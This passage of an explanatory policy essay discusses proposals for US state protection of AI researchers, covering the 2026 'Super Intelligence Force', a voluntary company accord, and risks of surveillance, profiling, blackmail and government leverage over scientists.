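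President Trump's Super Intelligence Force could take up the question. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The Force will also consult AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, as well as consumers and religious groups, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Trump did not explain what authority it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

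The Force's announced work so far is about systems and infrastructure. At its first meeting, in October, it set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure protection, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, spoke afterwards about attempts to overtake the United States in AI. He said companies and the government had to guard against espionage, and cited the recorder at OpenAI as an example. The reported plans do not include guarding anyone, though the law enforcement committee could still consider threats to lab staff.

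The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump a few days before he announced the Force also deals with AI systems. El Cronista reports that it calls for outside reviews and internal checks of what the companies' models can do. The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. If that period began with the announcement, it ends around the start of February 2027.

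### Objections to state protection

The simplest objection to protecting AI researchers is that it costs money and no state is known to have attacked one. Frazier replies that the benefits probably exceed the costs, because companies value these experts highly and AI could have an immense effect on the economy. But an expert's value to an employer doesn't show how likely an attack is, or how much a guard would reduce the danger. Publicly funded bodyguards for hundreds of people are hard to justify on present evidence. Warnings and information sharing are probably worth having even if state attacks are very rare, since they cost little and would also help against stalkers and angry strangers.

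Protection can become surveillance. In 1943 Boris Pash wanted Oppenheimer's bodyguards to monitor him, and if the FBI received reports about threats to AI researchers, it would also be looking for spies among them. Frazier suggests having the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, help design any programme, and wants clear lines of accountability. The government could go further and forbid guards from sharing what they learn about a researcher unless someone's life is in danger.

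Such a rule would be difficult to enforce, especially in counterintelligence cases that stay secret for years. Making the programme voluntary would not solve the problem either if a lab required staff to join before working on its best models.

Researchers born abroad have particular reason to be wary. Rehman argues that AI scientists born in China or Russia should have to go through a "draconian" naturalisation and security clearance process to stay in the United States. He also warns officials not to use screening as an excuse for blanket racial profiling, but it is hard to see how a rule for everyone born in two countries would avoid that.

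These researchers may also need help more than their colleagues do, because a foreign government can threaten relatives in their home country. If reporting a threat put their loyalty in question, many would keep quiet. Officials would learn about more cases of blackmail if they promised to treat a prompt report as a request for help and kept the people who provide protection separate from those who investigate staff. They would still have to consider the possibility that a blackmailed employee has already given something away.

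A government that guards a scientist can threaten to withdraw that protection, so a researcher who depended on federal guards might hesitate to criticise the president or refuse military work. Frazier recognises this danger and illustrates it with Nikolai Vavilov's arrest. Published criteria for protection, a right of appeal and the option to choose private guards at public expense would reduce this risk. Subsidising the labs' security would give officials less power over individual scientists but more over the companies, which might find it harder to turn down government contracts.

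Protecting AI researchers might suggest to a rival that the United States regards them as military assets. Under Parks's rule of thumb, excusing them from military service because their work was too valuable could strengthen the case for attacking them in a war. Guarding them should matter much less, since police protect judges and witnesses without making them combatants. The more practical danger, as with China's travel approvals, is that a rival might obtain the list of protected researchers.

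The government could reduce both problems by selecting people for protection based on the threats they face rather than their importance. A receptionist threatened by a stranger would qualify as readily as a chief scientist, and a stolen list of protected people would reveal much less about who mattered to the lab. But this approach would miss a researcher whom a foreign intelligence service was secretly watching, unless someone noticed the surveillance.
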